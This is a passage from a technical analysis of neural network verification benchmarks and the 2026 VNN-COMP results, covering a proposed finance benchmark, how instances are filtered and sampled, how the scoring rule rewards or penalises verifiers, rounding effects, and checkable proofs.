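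$$a \ge 62 > a' \;\Rightarrow\; f(x, a) \ge f(x, a').$$

The usual fairness property requires equal decisions at every age, which is stricter than this rule. A network that rejects a 25-year-old but accepts an otherwise identical 65-year-old violates the property without breaking the rule.

*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* states that regulation imposes monotonicity in credit scoring and insurance pricing, but the AI Act contains no explicit rule requiring it. The expectation of monotonicity probably comes in part from duties to explain decisions. Regulation B, for example, requires lenders to give the specific reasons for a refusal. If a lender cites "three late payments" but its network would have accepted the same applicant with four, the reason is misleading.

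Bank supervisors have also issued guidance on model risk, the danger of losses from wrong or misused models. In 2011 the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency asked banks to have models validated independently by examining whether the design is sound, monitoring the model in use and comparing its predictions with what happened. The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority published similar principles in 2023. A proof can support the examination of the design. For example, it can show that no applicant anywhere in the permitted ranges benefits from a late payment, which no finite set of tests can establish. A proof of this kind doesn't establish that the score predicts defaults or that it will still do so in a recession. It also applies to only one set of weights, so the bank needs a new proof whenever it retrains the network.

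### A proposed finance benchmark

The benchmark proposed below uses only data that anyone can obtain or simulate, and each part has specifications that a practitioner could defend.

| Part | Data | Specifications |
|---|---|---|
| Credit scoring | Public loan applications with named inputs | One more late payment never raises the score; applicants of 62 or older do at least as well as younger ones |
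| Fair lending | German Credit, with linked attributes changed together | Same decision when only the protected attribute changes |
| Option pricing | Prices simulated with a known formula | Price falls and is convex in the strike, within a tolerance |
| Trading | Simulated market | Holding stays within its limit; a larger holding never increases purchases |

A good choice for the credit part would be a dataset of about 10,000 home-equity credit applications from FICO, the company behind a widely used American credit score. For many inputs, its documentation lists whether the risk should rise or fall as the input increases, so the specifications would come from people who know the business rather than from verifier developers. The pricing part needs no customer data, and its authors can use the known formula to measure the error $e$ and set the tolerance from it.

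Each part should contain an ordinary network and one trained to satisfy the specifications, and report the accuracy of both and of a monotone tree ensemble trained on the same data. These figures would show how much the guarantee reduces accuracy and whether a network is worth using. Every specification should use the units of the application and explicitly state any constraints involving whole numbers, categories and sums. A short program should check that each counterexample is a possible applicant, price or order. Fraud detection should be added only when a public dataset with named inputs is available, because its specifications, like those for malware, depend on what an opponent can change.

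## How should networks, input regions and difficulty be chosen for a benchmark?

A benchmark in finance or any other field also needs a rule for choosing its instances. Proposers usually have far more candidates than the competition can run, and many are either trivial or impossible for current verifiers to solve. Proposers therefore filter the candidates or adjust their difficulty, which changes what a score means.

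### Filtering by attack and by simple bounds

The ViT benchmark leaves out every image that an attack breaks or that simple bounds can verify, so the remaining properties probably hold but are hard to prove. This suits developers who want to improve their bounds. However, the benchmark's proposers warn that a wrong proof can go unnoticed because the set contains almost no counterexamples.

The 2026 results show why the warning matters. Ladner and colleagues report that ACT, a tool from the University of New South Wales, returned unsat on all 200 instances, while α,β-CROWN came next with 123. ACT may be much better at transformers, or some of its proofs may be wrong. No tool found a counterexample, so the results don't show which. There is some reason to doubt ACT's proofs, because it proved only 35 CIFAR100 instances, compared with 127 for α,β-CROWN, and received ten penalties on other benchmarks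 for wrong or unsupported answers.

For CIFAR100, the same proposers removed images that simple bounds could verify but kept some with counterexamples, about 18% of the set, to catch unsound tools. A tool that always returned unsat would contradict the 33 counterexamples that verifiers found in 2026.

Eight of the 30 benchmarks produced only one kind of verdict that year. Verifiers found only proofs on NN4Sys, VGGNet16, ViT and YOLO, and only counterexamples on traffic signs, monotonic ACAS Xu, smart_turn_multimodal and the Collins Aerospace detection benchmark. If every settled instance has a counterexample, a good attack search scores as well as a verifier.

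The mix of verdicts can also decide which tool looks best. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, tested a new branch-and-bound method on 500 instances, 100 for each of five MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. Of the two existing tools they used for comparison, α,β-CROWN proved 364 instances and found 7 counterexamples, while Oliva, which is designed to find counterexamples quickly, proved 284 and found 44. α,β-CROWN therefore settled more instances overall. With equal numbers of true and false properties, Oliva would probably have come out ahead, since it found six times as many counterexamples and 78% as many proofs. (α,β-CROWN found more counterexamples than any other tool in the 2026 competition, so its low number here may come from its settings.)

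### From a score to a share of safe inputs

The share of filtered instances that a verifier proves is not the share of inputs on which the network is safe. Suppose a proposer draws $N$ images, simple bounds prove $B$ of them, and $R$ remain after filtering. If a verifier proves a share $s$ of the remaining images, the certified share of all the images is

$$\frac{B + sR}{N}.$$

Two invented networks show how far the two figures can differ:

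| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Images drawn | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Misclassified, or broken by an attack | 150 | 750 |
| Proved by simple bounds | 700 | 100 |
| Left in the benchmark | 150 | 150 |
| Proved by the verifier | 90 (60%) | 90 (60%) |
| Certified share of all images | 79% | 19% |

The benchmark score is 60% for both. Even a benchmark without an attack filter usually leaves out some failures. König, Bosman and colleagues (2024) note in *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification* that the 2022 competition excluded images that the network already misclassified. Proposers could solve this problem with almost no effort by publishing how many candidates each filter removed.

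### Sampling across levels of difficulty

Challenging Certified Training keeps instances of every difficulty. Its proposer, Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University, sorted the 60,000 α,β-CROWN checks on its six networks by solving time and sampled from each band:

| Solving time | Instances per network | Instances in total |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 seconds | 2 | 12 |
| 10 to 100 seconds | 2 | 12 |
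| 100 to 1,000 seconds | 3 | 18 |
| Timeout | 3 | 18 |

Checks that timed out make up 30% of the benchmark but only 5% of the original checks (2,994 of 60,000). In the competition, with an average time limit of six minutes, α,β-CROWN settled 38 of the 60 instances. The two quickest bands contain only 24 instances, so it settled at least 14 of the 36 slow ones.

This design lets readers estimate results for all 60,000 checks by weighting each instance by the size of its band divided by the number of instances sampled from it. However, Ladner and colleagues give only the size of the timeout band. The estimate would also be rough. For one CIFAR-10 network, three instances represent 1,433 timeouts, which are far too few instances for a reliable estimate. If a new verifier proved one of the three, the estimated certified accuracy would rise by 4.8 percentage points.

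The bands also reflect difficulty for only one tool, α,β-CROWN. An instance that takes α,β-CROWN 15 minutes may take another verifier ten seconds, and the timeout band contains only instances on which α,β-CROWN failed. The CIFAR100 filter has a similar bias, because it removes every instance that the simplest method inside α,β-CROWN can prove, even if other tools would fail on it. Proposers can reduce the bias by sorting or filtering with several verifiers that work differently.

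### Tuned, random and rewritten instances

Tuning the power-grid benchmark ml4acopf against a simple attack makes its instances hard, because it puts them close to the border between true and false. But if a proposer tunes the tolerance separately for each network, poor networks get looser tolerances than good ones, and both may achieve the same score.

TLL Verify Bench leaves the difficulty to chance. James Ferlez of the University of California, Irvine, proposed it to compare general verifiers with fast algorithms made for one architecture, the two-level lattice. Each network has two inputs between −2 and 2, and the specification requires the output to stay above or below a random number. The number should be equally likely to lie inside or outside the network's output range, and the direction is random too. If the number lies inside the range, the property fails in either direction. If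 it lies outside, the property fails in one direction and holds in the other. The probability of a counterexample is therefore

$$\tfrac12 \times 1 + \tfrac12 \times \tfrac12 = \tfrac34.$$

About 24 of the 32 instances should thus have counterexamples, but in 2026 only 12 did. Chance would produce 12 or fewer in less than one in 100,000 sets. If the random numbers nearly always lay outside the output range, the expected number would be 16, and 12 would be unremarkable. The instances are also easy. SobolBox gave the right verdict on all 32, although it samples inputs and cannot prove anything.

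A proposer can control the difficulty more directly by setting the limit on the output relative to $M$, the largest output that a thorough search finds. The specifications can require $f(x) \le M + m$ for margins $m$ of 1, 0.1 and 0.01, where a smaller margin needs tighter bounds. A slightly negative margin gives an instance with a known counterexample. In an applied benchmark, the limit should come from the application instead, but publishing its distance from $M$ would still show how strict it is.

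Relusplitter is a program that makes existing instances harder. Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen, who proposed it, argue that many older instances are now too easy or too hard for comparing modern verifiers, as Kaulen and colleagues report. The program looks for stable ReLUs, which stay active or stay inactive for every allowed input, and rewrites the network so that a verifier has to handle unstable ones.

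A single ReLU shows the principle. If its input $z$ always lies between 1 and 3, the ReLU is always active and needs no split. Before $z$ reaches this ReLU, one can replace it with

$$2 + \text{ReLU}(z - 2) - \text{ReLU}(2 - z),$$

which equals $z$ for every value of $z$. But $z - 2$ lies between −1 and 1, so both new ReLUs are unstable. Typical linear bounds now place the result only within 0.5 of $z$, although the verifier knew it exactly before.

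The rewritten instances have three times the time limit of the originals, and α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 120 instances in the benchmark. The added difficulty would not arise in practice, since nobody would deploy the rewritten network when the original computes the same function with fewer ReLUs. A tool modified to undo the rewriting would score better without becoming more useful. The rewriting is more valuable as a test for errors in tools, because both versions must get the same verdict unless rounding changes it.

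### SuperSimple as a measure of ease

The results of SuperSimple, Kaulen's minimal verifier, show which benchmarks no longer need an advanced tool. It settled 1,551 of 3,373 instances (46%) in the 2026 regular track, though more than half of the settled instances came from safeNLP. The table compares its results with α,β-CROWN's.

| Benchmark | Counterexamples: SuperSimple / α,β-CROWN | Proofs: SuperSimple / α,β-CROWN |
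|---|---|---|
| MalBeWare | 29 / 29 | 120 / 121 |
| CORA | 126 / 127 | 21 / 25 |
| Distribution shift | 8 / 8 | 53 / 64 |
| safeNLP | 662 / 662 | 161 / 418 |
| Relusplitter | 24 / 24 | 28 / 96 |
| ACAS Xu | 38 / 47 | 54 / 139 |
| ml4acopf | 0 / 6 | 17 / 62 |
| CIFAR100 | 33 / 33 | 0 / 127 |
| Challenging Certified Training | 11 / 11 | 0 / 27 |

The known counterexamples are mostly easy to find, so these benchmarks test attack search much less than they test proofs. The main exceptions are ACAS Xu and ml4acopf, and the ml4acopf result is expected because its proposers tuned it against the same kind of attack. The missing proofs on CIFAR100 also result from its filter. On the CORA benchmark, the winner and the runner-up differ by only five instances out of 180, although there are 28 instances that neither tool settled.

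An easy benchmark can still be good news for users. A malware analyst, for example, doesn't need a stronger tool if a short, free program can produce a proof on an ordinary processor. Organisers could stop scoring such a benchmark and keep it as a routine check for new tools.

### Which networks to include

Parameter count is a poor basis for choosing networks. α,β-CROWN settled all 18 instances on VGGNet16, which has 138 million parameters, but only 61.5% of those on the vision transformers (ViT), which have fewer than 80,000. Some VGGNet16 specifications let only one pixel change, and the ViT benchmark excluded easy instances. A benchmark should include networks of the size people use for the task, with some smaller versions to show where verifiers begin to fail.

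The networks should also be accurate, because a proof about a network that nobody would use has little practical value. The two TinyImageNet networks in Challenging Certified Training classify only 41% and 42% of ordinary images correctly. In the traffic-sign benchmark, two networks reach 95% to 96% accuracy on German signs, while the third, whose parameters are all binary, reaches 82%. Proposers should publish each network's accuracy next to that of the best available network for the same task, so that readers can see how much accuracy was given up for easier verification.

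### Seeds, tuning and the time budget

Developers see the competition's benchmarks in advance and can adapt their tools to them. König and colleagues contrast this with practitioners, who usually run a verifier with its default settings and may be unable to tune it. Among the 2026 entrants, NNV's developers choose a solving strategy for each benchmark, while NeuralSAT's developers say that their tool needs no tuning.

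Drawing new instances after the tools are final makes it harder to tune tools for particular instances. The Collins RUL benchmark's script can do this by generating robustness and monotonicity properties around different test points from a new random seed. But new instances make results harder to compare between years. If a tool can settle 70% of all possible instances, its result on 60 random ones will typically differ from 70% by about six percentage points. Any filtering must also be repeated for each new seed, which for CIFAR100 requires a graphics processor.

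A benchmark could therefore have a fixed public part for measuring progress and a second part that the organisers draw after the deadline. Ladner and colleagues' ideas for future competitions include reducing tool tuning and using benchmarks to track progress from year to year.

The six-hour limit also requires a choice between, for example, six instances of one hour and 1,080 of 20 seconds. Many short instances give a more precise average but leave out problems that need a long search. The timeouts in the experiments for Challenging Certified Training alone took 832 hours of computing, or nearly 35 days.

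Time limits should reflect how people will use the proof. An aircraft manufacturer could spend a week verifying a property that has to hold for years, while a bank that retrains its model every night needs an answer by morning. Organizers could run a few instances with very long limits outside the competition and publish those results separately.

Closely related instances also use the budget without adding much information. The traffic-sign benchmark tests each image at $\varepsilon$ = 1, 3, 5, 10 and 15. A counterexample at 3 also works at 5, 10 and 15, so the 36 counterexamples from 2026 could come from just nine distinct ones, one for each combination of image and network. Searching for the largest provable $\varepsilon$ and the smallest $\varepsilon$ with a counterexample would give more information about each image.

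### Specifications that hold trivially

A specification is trivially true if it would hold for almost any network. Its precondition may allow no inputs, its output limit may be far too wide, or a final layer may enforce the limit whatever the rest of the network does.

Proposers can detect most such cases before they publish a benchmark:

- Find at least one input that meets the precondition. This also catches contradictory assertions.
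- Run the verifier on an untrained network with random weights. If the property still holds, the proof gives no evidence about what the real network has learned.
- Tighten the limit until a counterexample appears. If the limit is 1,500 and the largest output found is 20, the specification allows far more than the network ever does.

A property that an untrained network satisfies may still be worth proving, because a safety requirement matters even when it is easy to meet. But its instances should not count as evidence that training worked or that a verifier is powerful.

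### Reporting coverage of the operating range

For a network with few inputs, proposers can divide the whole operating range into cells and report how much of it has a proof, a counterexample or no answer. They should report these shares both by cell size and by how often the system visits each cell. Suppose a verifier proves 90 of 100 equal cells, finds counterexamples in two and gives no answer for eight. If recorded flights spend 29% of their time in the eight unanswered cells and 1% in the two with counterexamples, the proven share is 90% by volume but 70% by flight time. The verifier should further divide any cell with a counterexample, as FairQuant does.

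When a network has thousands of inputs, dividing the input space into cells is impossible, so proposers have to sample. They can draw recorded situations at random, without any filtering, and try to prove the property in a region around each. If the verifier succeeds for 285 of 300 situations, the certified share is 95%, with a margin of about 2.5 percentage points either way. This figure applies only to conditions like those in the records, so the report should give the time and place of recording. A sample of this size can also miss rare failures. Even if none of the 300 regions contained a counterexample, up to about 1% of such regions encountered in use could still contain one, at the 95% confidence level.

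## How should verifiers be scored, and when can a verdict be trusted?

VNN-COMP gives a tool 10 points for a correct verdict, whether that is a proof or a counterexample, and none for a timeout or "unknown". A wrong verdict costs 150 points. The organisers then scale each benchmark so that the best tool on it gets 100 points, and add up the results. Three invented tools on 100 instances show how this works:

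| Tool | Right | Wrong | Unsettled | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 0 | 40 | 600 |
| B | 80 | 1 | 19 | 650 |
| C | 80 | 2 | 18 | 500 |

Tool B wins despite its wrong answer, but a second wrong answer would put it last. A missing answer scores 10 points less than a right one and a wrong answer scores 160 less, so a wrong answer is 16 times as bad as none under this rule. That is a low standard for a proof, because a tool gains points on average by answering whenever its answer has more than a $150/160 = 93.75\%$ chance of being right.

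In practice the standard can be even lower, because the organisers usually don't know the right answers. If two tools disagree, the one that reports a counterexample has to supply it, and a valid counterexample makes every unsat verdict on that instance wrong. If no tool finds a counterexample, an incorrect unsat verdict earns 10 points. When the chance that some tool finds an existing counterexample is below one in 16, returning unsat gains points on average, however unsure the tool is.

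The scaling gives instances in different benchmarks very different weights. If the best tool solves everything, each of the 12 cersyve instances is worth 8.3 points of the total, and each of the 1,080 safeNLP instances is worth 0.09. The effect of a mistake also depends on the benchmark's size. A tool with 11 right answers and one wrong one on cersyve gets $110 - 150 = -40$ points, which counts as zero, so it loses its whole score for that benchmark. One wrong answer on safeNLP, with the rest right, lowers the tool's score by 1.5 points.

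A negative total on a benchmark counts as zero, so once a tool's total is below zero, further mistakes on that benchmark don't lower its score. A program that returned unsat for every instance would fail on most benchmarks, but it would get full marks on the four where verifiers found only proofs, and some points on LinearizeNN and MetaRoom. Scored against the 2026 verdicts, it would have totaled about 477 and beaten two of the 13 real tools.

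### The results of 2026

The table gives the results that Ladner and colleagues report for the 3,373 instances of the regular track. The last column combines wrong verdicts with claimed counterexamples that were missing or invalid.

| Place | Tool | Score | Instances settled | Wrong or unsupported answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 1 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | 0 |
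| 3 | PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 0 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 94 |
| 5 | NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,991 | 0 |
| 6 | CORA | 1,055.5 | 1,776 | 1 |
| 7 | Bright | 1,000.5 | 2,048 | 0 |
| 8 | n2v | 984.5 | 1,677 | 0 |
| 9 | SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 | 14 |
| 10 | ACT | 650.3 | 1,558 | 10 |
| 11 | nnenum | 489.3 | 1,378 | 58 |
| 12 | SobolBox | 450.8 | 559 | 2 |
| 13 | Agate | 0 | 254 | 955 |

The ranking favours verifiers that enter many benchmarks. Bright entered only 11 and came seventh, but it scored at least as high as fifth-placed NNV on all 11, so an engineer with an ordinary ReLU network might be better off with Bright.

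Penalties kept NeuralSAT out of third place. Of its 94 penalties, 86 were on safeNLP, where it scored zero despite 963 correct answers. If it had returned "unknown" on those 86 instances, it would have earned 89 points there and finished about one point ahead of PyRAT, which came third.

Agate's 955 penalties show why the last column needs careful reading. Its developer, David Shriver, reports that a last-minute bug made the program write out invalid counterexamples. Agate received 661 penalties on safeNLP, where 662 instances have a counterexample, so most of its verdicts there were probably right and only the evidence was wrong. This kind of error is a nuisance for users, but the published counts do not separate it from false proofs, which can put a faulty network into service.

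Vibecheck came second in its first year. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding assistant, and call it "vibe-coded". It combines established techniques with a branch-and-bound solver for graphics processors that they describe as "maybe new". More than half of the gap between its score and α,β-CROWN's comes from the traffic-sign benchmark, where Vibecheck found 22 counterexamples and α,β-CROWN found 36.

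The tool's lack of penalties is good evidence that its 1,161 counterexamples are correct, because the organisers checked each one by running the network. The evidence for its 1,947 proofs is weaker. Other tools failed to find counterexamples, and verifiers that partly use the same methods agreed with the results. The same difference applies to every tool in the table, regardless of who or what wrote its code.

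Agreement between tools can be weak evidence that a verdict is correct. SobolBox samples inputs and does not prove its verdicts, yet it received full credit for 115 unsat verdicts on ACAS Xu because no tool contradicted them. NNV and n2v also include statistical methods with only probabilistic guarantees, and the competition records their results under the same label, unsat.

### When does a counterexample count?

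A counterexample should be the easiest verdict to check, since anyone can run the network on it. But Wu (2025) told participants in *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report* that some inputs violated the specification on one machine and not on another.

Rounding can make the same network produce slightly different outputs on different processors and software libraries, because they add numbers in different orders. In the common 32-bit number format, for example, the next number after 16,777,216 is 16,777,218. Adding 1 to 16,777,216 twice leaves it unchanged, because each sum rounds back down, but adding the two ones together first gives 16,777,218. If an output lies very close to the limit set by the property, the difference can determine whether the property fails.

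The organisers therefore published two sets of 2025 results, one with no tolerance when checking counterexamples and one with a small tolerance. The choice only swapped the tools in fifth and sixth place, which Kaulen and colleagues identify as NNV and nnenum.

A tolerance on inputs lets one tool prove the original property while another finds a counterexample just outside the allowed inputs, and both count as correct. The 2026 rule removed that tolerance. The organisers ran each submitted input through a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running networks, on a CPU. They accepted outputs that fell short of violating the property by at most 0.0001, but a counterexample that relied on this margin could not be used to penalise another tool's proof.

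For example, let the network compute $f(x) = 2x$ for $0 \le x \le 1$, and let the property be $f(x) \le 2$. The property is true, and a counterexample would need an output above 2.

| Submitted input | Output | Judgement in 2026 | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00001 | 2.00002 | Wrong, because the input is outside the range | −150 |
| 1 | 2 | Accepted within the tolerance | 10 |
| 0.9 | 1.8 | Wrong, because the output is too low | −150 |

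A tool that returns unsat here also gets 10 points, so contradictory answers can still both earn full marks. The new cruise control benchmark apparently contains such a case. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise and acknowledge that it cannot settle borderline cases independently of the software and hardware.

A manufacturer has an easier task than the organisers because only the device that will run the network matters, and it can test every counterexample on that device. It should also treat near misses as failures, since a controller that stays within its limit by only 0.00001 has no useful safety margin.

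### Tests with known answers

Two VNN-COMP benchmarks exist to catch faulty verifiers. SoundnessBench, from the α,β-CROWN team, has 60 instances, some with counterexamples deliberately hidden from the usual attack search. The results of 2026 were:

| Tool | Proofs | Counterexamples | Penalties | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vibecheck | 14 | 39 | 0 | 530 |
| α,β-CROWN | 14 | 45 | 1 | 440 |
| PyRAT | 14 | 7 | 0 | 210 |
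| n2v | 0 | 14 | 0 | 140 |
| CORA | 14 | 0 | 0 | 140 |
| SuperSimple | 11 | 0 | 0 | 110 |
| NeuralSAT | 14 | 13 | 8 | −930 |

The counterexamples were hidden well enough that SuperSimple's attack search found none of them. α,β-CROWN gave six more correct answers than Vibecheck but lost the benchmark because of a single penalty. No tool proved more than 14 properties, which is consistent with a set of 14 true and 46 false properties. If that is the split, all eight of NeuralSAT's penalties were for false properties, but it is unclear whether it claimed to have proved them or submitted invalid counterexamples.

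SAT ReLU takes its known answers from logic. Its proposer, Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester, generated 50 random formulas that can be satisfied and 50 that cannot, with up to 100 yes-or-no variables each. He turned each formula into a network with one hidden layer and two outputs. The first output reaches 1 if the input satisfies the formula. The second is positive if any input differs from 0 and 1, and the specification rejects such inputs by requiring this output to be at most 0. One function that can do this for a single variable is

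$$\text{ReLU}(x) - \text{ReLU}(2x - 1),$$

which is zero at $x = 0$ and $x = 1$ and positive in between.

Four tools (α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, NeuralSAT and Bright) solved all 100 instances. CORA solved 99 and received a penalty on the other. SuperSimple solved 65 and received 14 penalties. Its method is sound in exact arithmetic, so rounding may explain the penalties. The second output is exactly zero at every valid counterexample and positive right next to it, so the counterexample only just meets the condition. If rounding raises a verifier's lower bound on this output from 0 to 0.00000001, the verifier will rule out a real counterexample and return unsat.

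These tests cover only the parts of a verifier that they use. Both benchmarks consist of simple networks, mostly with fully connected or convolutional layers, and neither includes a transformer. They therefore provide little evidence about whether ACT's 200 unchallenged proofs on the ViT benchmark are correct. ACT's claimed proofs also lowered the other tools' scores. α,β-CROWN proved 123 instances and got 61.5 points, but would have got 100 without ACT. If somebody showed that just 13 of ACT's proofs were false, ACT's score on the ViT benchmark would fall to zero.

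The organisers apparently did not use the correct answers to judge the tools in 2026, even when they were known, but they plan to explore doing so in future competitions. Until then, a false proof on SoundnessBench counts as wrong only if another tool finds the hidden counterexample.

### Proofs about real numbers and programs that round

A proof about exact real numbers can fail for a finished product that rounds, as an extreme example shows:

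$$f(x) = \text{ReLU}(x + 16{,}777{,}216) - 16{,}777{,}216, \qquad 0 \le x \le 1.5.$$

In exact arithmetic $f(x) = x$, so a proof that the output never exceeds 1.6 is correct. In 32-bit arithmetic, the sum for $x = 1.5$ rounds up to 16,777,218 and the program outputs 2. Trained networks rarely contain such large numbers, and their rounding errors are usually tiny, but a proof in exact arithmetic does not cover them.

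The verifier's own calculations also introduce rounding errors. Its developers can keep the results sound by always rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up, but this makes the verifier slower. PyRAT's developers claim that it is sound despite rounding, but in 2026 they limited that claim to calculations on a CPU. PyRAT ran on a CPU in 2025 and on a machine with a GPU in 2026, so the claim may not cover all its recent proofs.

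Safe rounding in the verifier does not by itself account for rounding in the network. Proving a stricter property can cover this. If rounding can change the output by at most 0.001, a proof of $f(x) \le 1.499$ guarantees that the running program's output does not exceed 1.5. The 0.001 limit needs its own justification, because comparing 32-bit with 64-bit results on many inputs gives only an estimate.

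Verifying the program's code avoids this estimate, because a software verifier can model how each operation rounds. But the eight software verifiers tested on NeuroCodeBench, the collection of networks written in C, solved on average only 11% of the tasks correctly and gave wrong verdicts on 3%. By these averages, about one in five definite answers was wrong, and the score under VNN-COMP's rule would be $11 \times 10 - 3 \times 150 = -340$ points per 100 tasks.

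The best neural network verifiers settle over 90% of their competition instances, but they solve an easier problem than software verifiers do, and on different networks. For a small controller, an engineer could combine the two approaches by proving the property of the ideal network with a neural network verifier and checking the code of individual layers with a software verifier.

### Proofs that another program can check

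A verifier can support an unsat verdict by outputting a proof for a separate program to check. The checker can be much simpler than the verifier because it does not have to find the proof.

Take the earlier network $y = |x|$ on $-1 \le x \le 1$ with the property $y \le 1.5$. A counterexample would need $y > 1.5$. The verifier splits at zero, and on the right half three inequalities must hold together:

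$$1.5 < y, \qquad y \le x, \qquad x \le 1.$$

Adding the three inequalities cancels $x$ and $y$ and leaves $1.5 < 1$, which is impossible. The left half works the same way with $-x$ in place of $x$. The proof consists of the split and, for each half, the instruction to add the three inequalities. In larger cases, each inequality also needs a weight. Farkas' lemma guarantees that suitable weights exist whenever a set of linear inequalities has no solution. A checker confirms that the cases cover every allowed input and then repeats the sums, with exact fractions if necessary.

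Isac, Barrett and colleagues added proofs of this kind to the Marabou verifier in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022). In 2025, Elboher and colleagues extended the idea to verifiers that first simplify the network, which requires a second proof that the simplification is safe. The NeuralSAT team has also published a method for generating and checking proofs.

Proof size is an obstacle. Reluplex's proofs of the first ACAS Xu property averaged about 37,000 splits each. If every case required 1,000 eight-byte weights, one proof would take up about 300 megabytes. Modern verifiers often need fewer splits, but they optimise their bounds in rounded arithmetic on graphics processors, and turning those bounds into exact proofs takes extra work.

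VNN-COMP does not yet require proofs for unsat verdicts, though Ladner and colleagues call this a long-term goal. A checked proof would remove the need to trust the verifier's search code, including any written by an AI assistant. It would not reveal a badly chosen specification, and the checker would still have to read the network file correctly.

### Scores for people who use the networks

A false proof harms some users more than others. Suppose an unsettled instance takes one day of manual review, a false proof does as much harm as losing $C$ days, and tool B's wrong answer in the first example is a false proof. Tool A's total is then 40 days and tool B's is $19 + C$, so B is the better choice only if $C$ is below 21. $C$ could be in the thousands for an aircraft controller, but it may be small for a filter that passes its results to a human analyst.

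No fixed penalty suits both users, so organisers should publish the numbers of false proofs, invalid counterexamples and unsettled instances separately for every benchmark. ARCH-COMP does not rank its tools and already leaves the weighing to the reader. With separate counts, someone with a safety-critical application could exclude every tool with a false proof and rank the rest by the share of instances they settle. Vibecheck would have come first on that basis in 2026, unless α,β-CROWN's only penalty was for an invalid counterexample, which would not have excluded it. Users should consider only tools that took part in tests with known answers, because developers could otherwise protect a clean record by skipping those tests.

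The tools should also run without tuning for each benchmark, since most practitioners use the default settings. Organisers could run each tool with its developers' settings and again with the defaults, and publish the difference in results.

Since 2025, a tool's speed has not affected its score as long as it finishes within the time limit, which the organisers extend to allow for each tool's start-up time. Start-up took between 0.9 seconds (nnenum) and 10.9 seconds (ACT). Starting ACT separately for each of the 1,080 safeNLP instances would take over three hours, compared with 16 minutes for nnenum. A user who has to check a retrained network every night should therefore look at running time including start-up.

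Users can also test a verifier on their own network with little effort. They can set the limit slightly below the largest output they have found and ask for a proof with the attack search switched off. Because that output already breaks the limit, an unsat verdict means there is a fault in the tool, the file conversion or the specification. Running two verifiers that use different methods gives further protection, but they can make the same mistakes if they share software, as SuperSimple and α,β-CROWN share a bounding library.

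When lives depend on a property, a tool that settles 70% of instances with checkable proofs can be worth more than one that settles 95% without them. Checkable proofs are especially important for closed-source tools such as PyRAT, because outsiders could check the proofs even though they cannot inspect the code.
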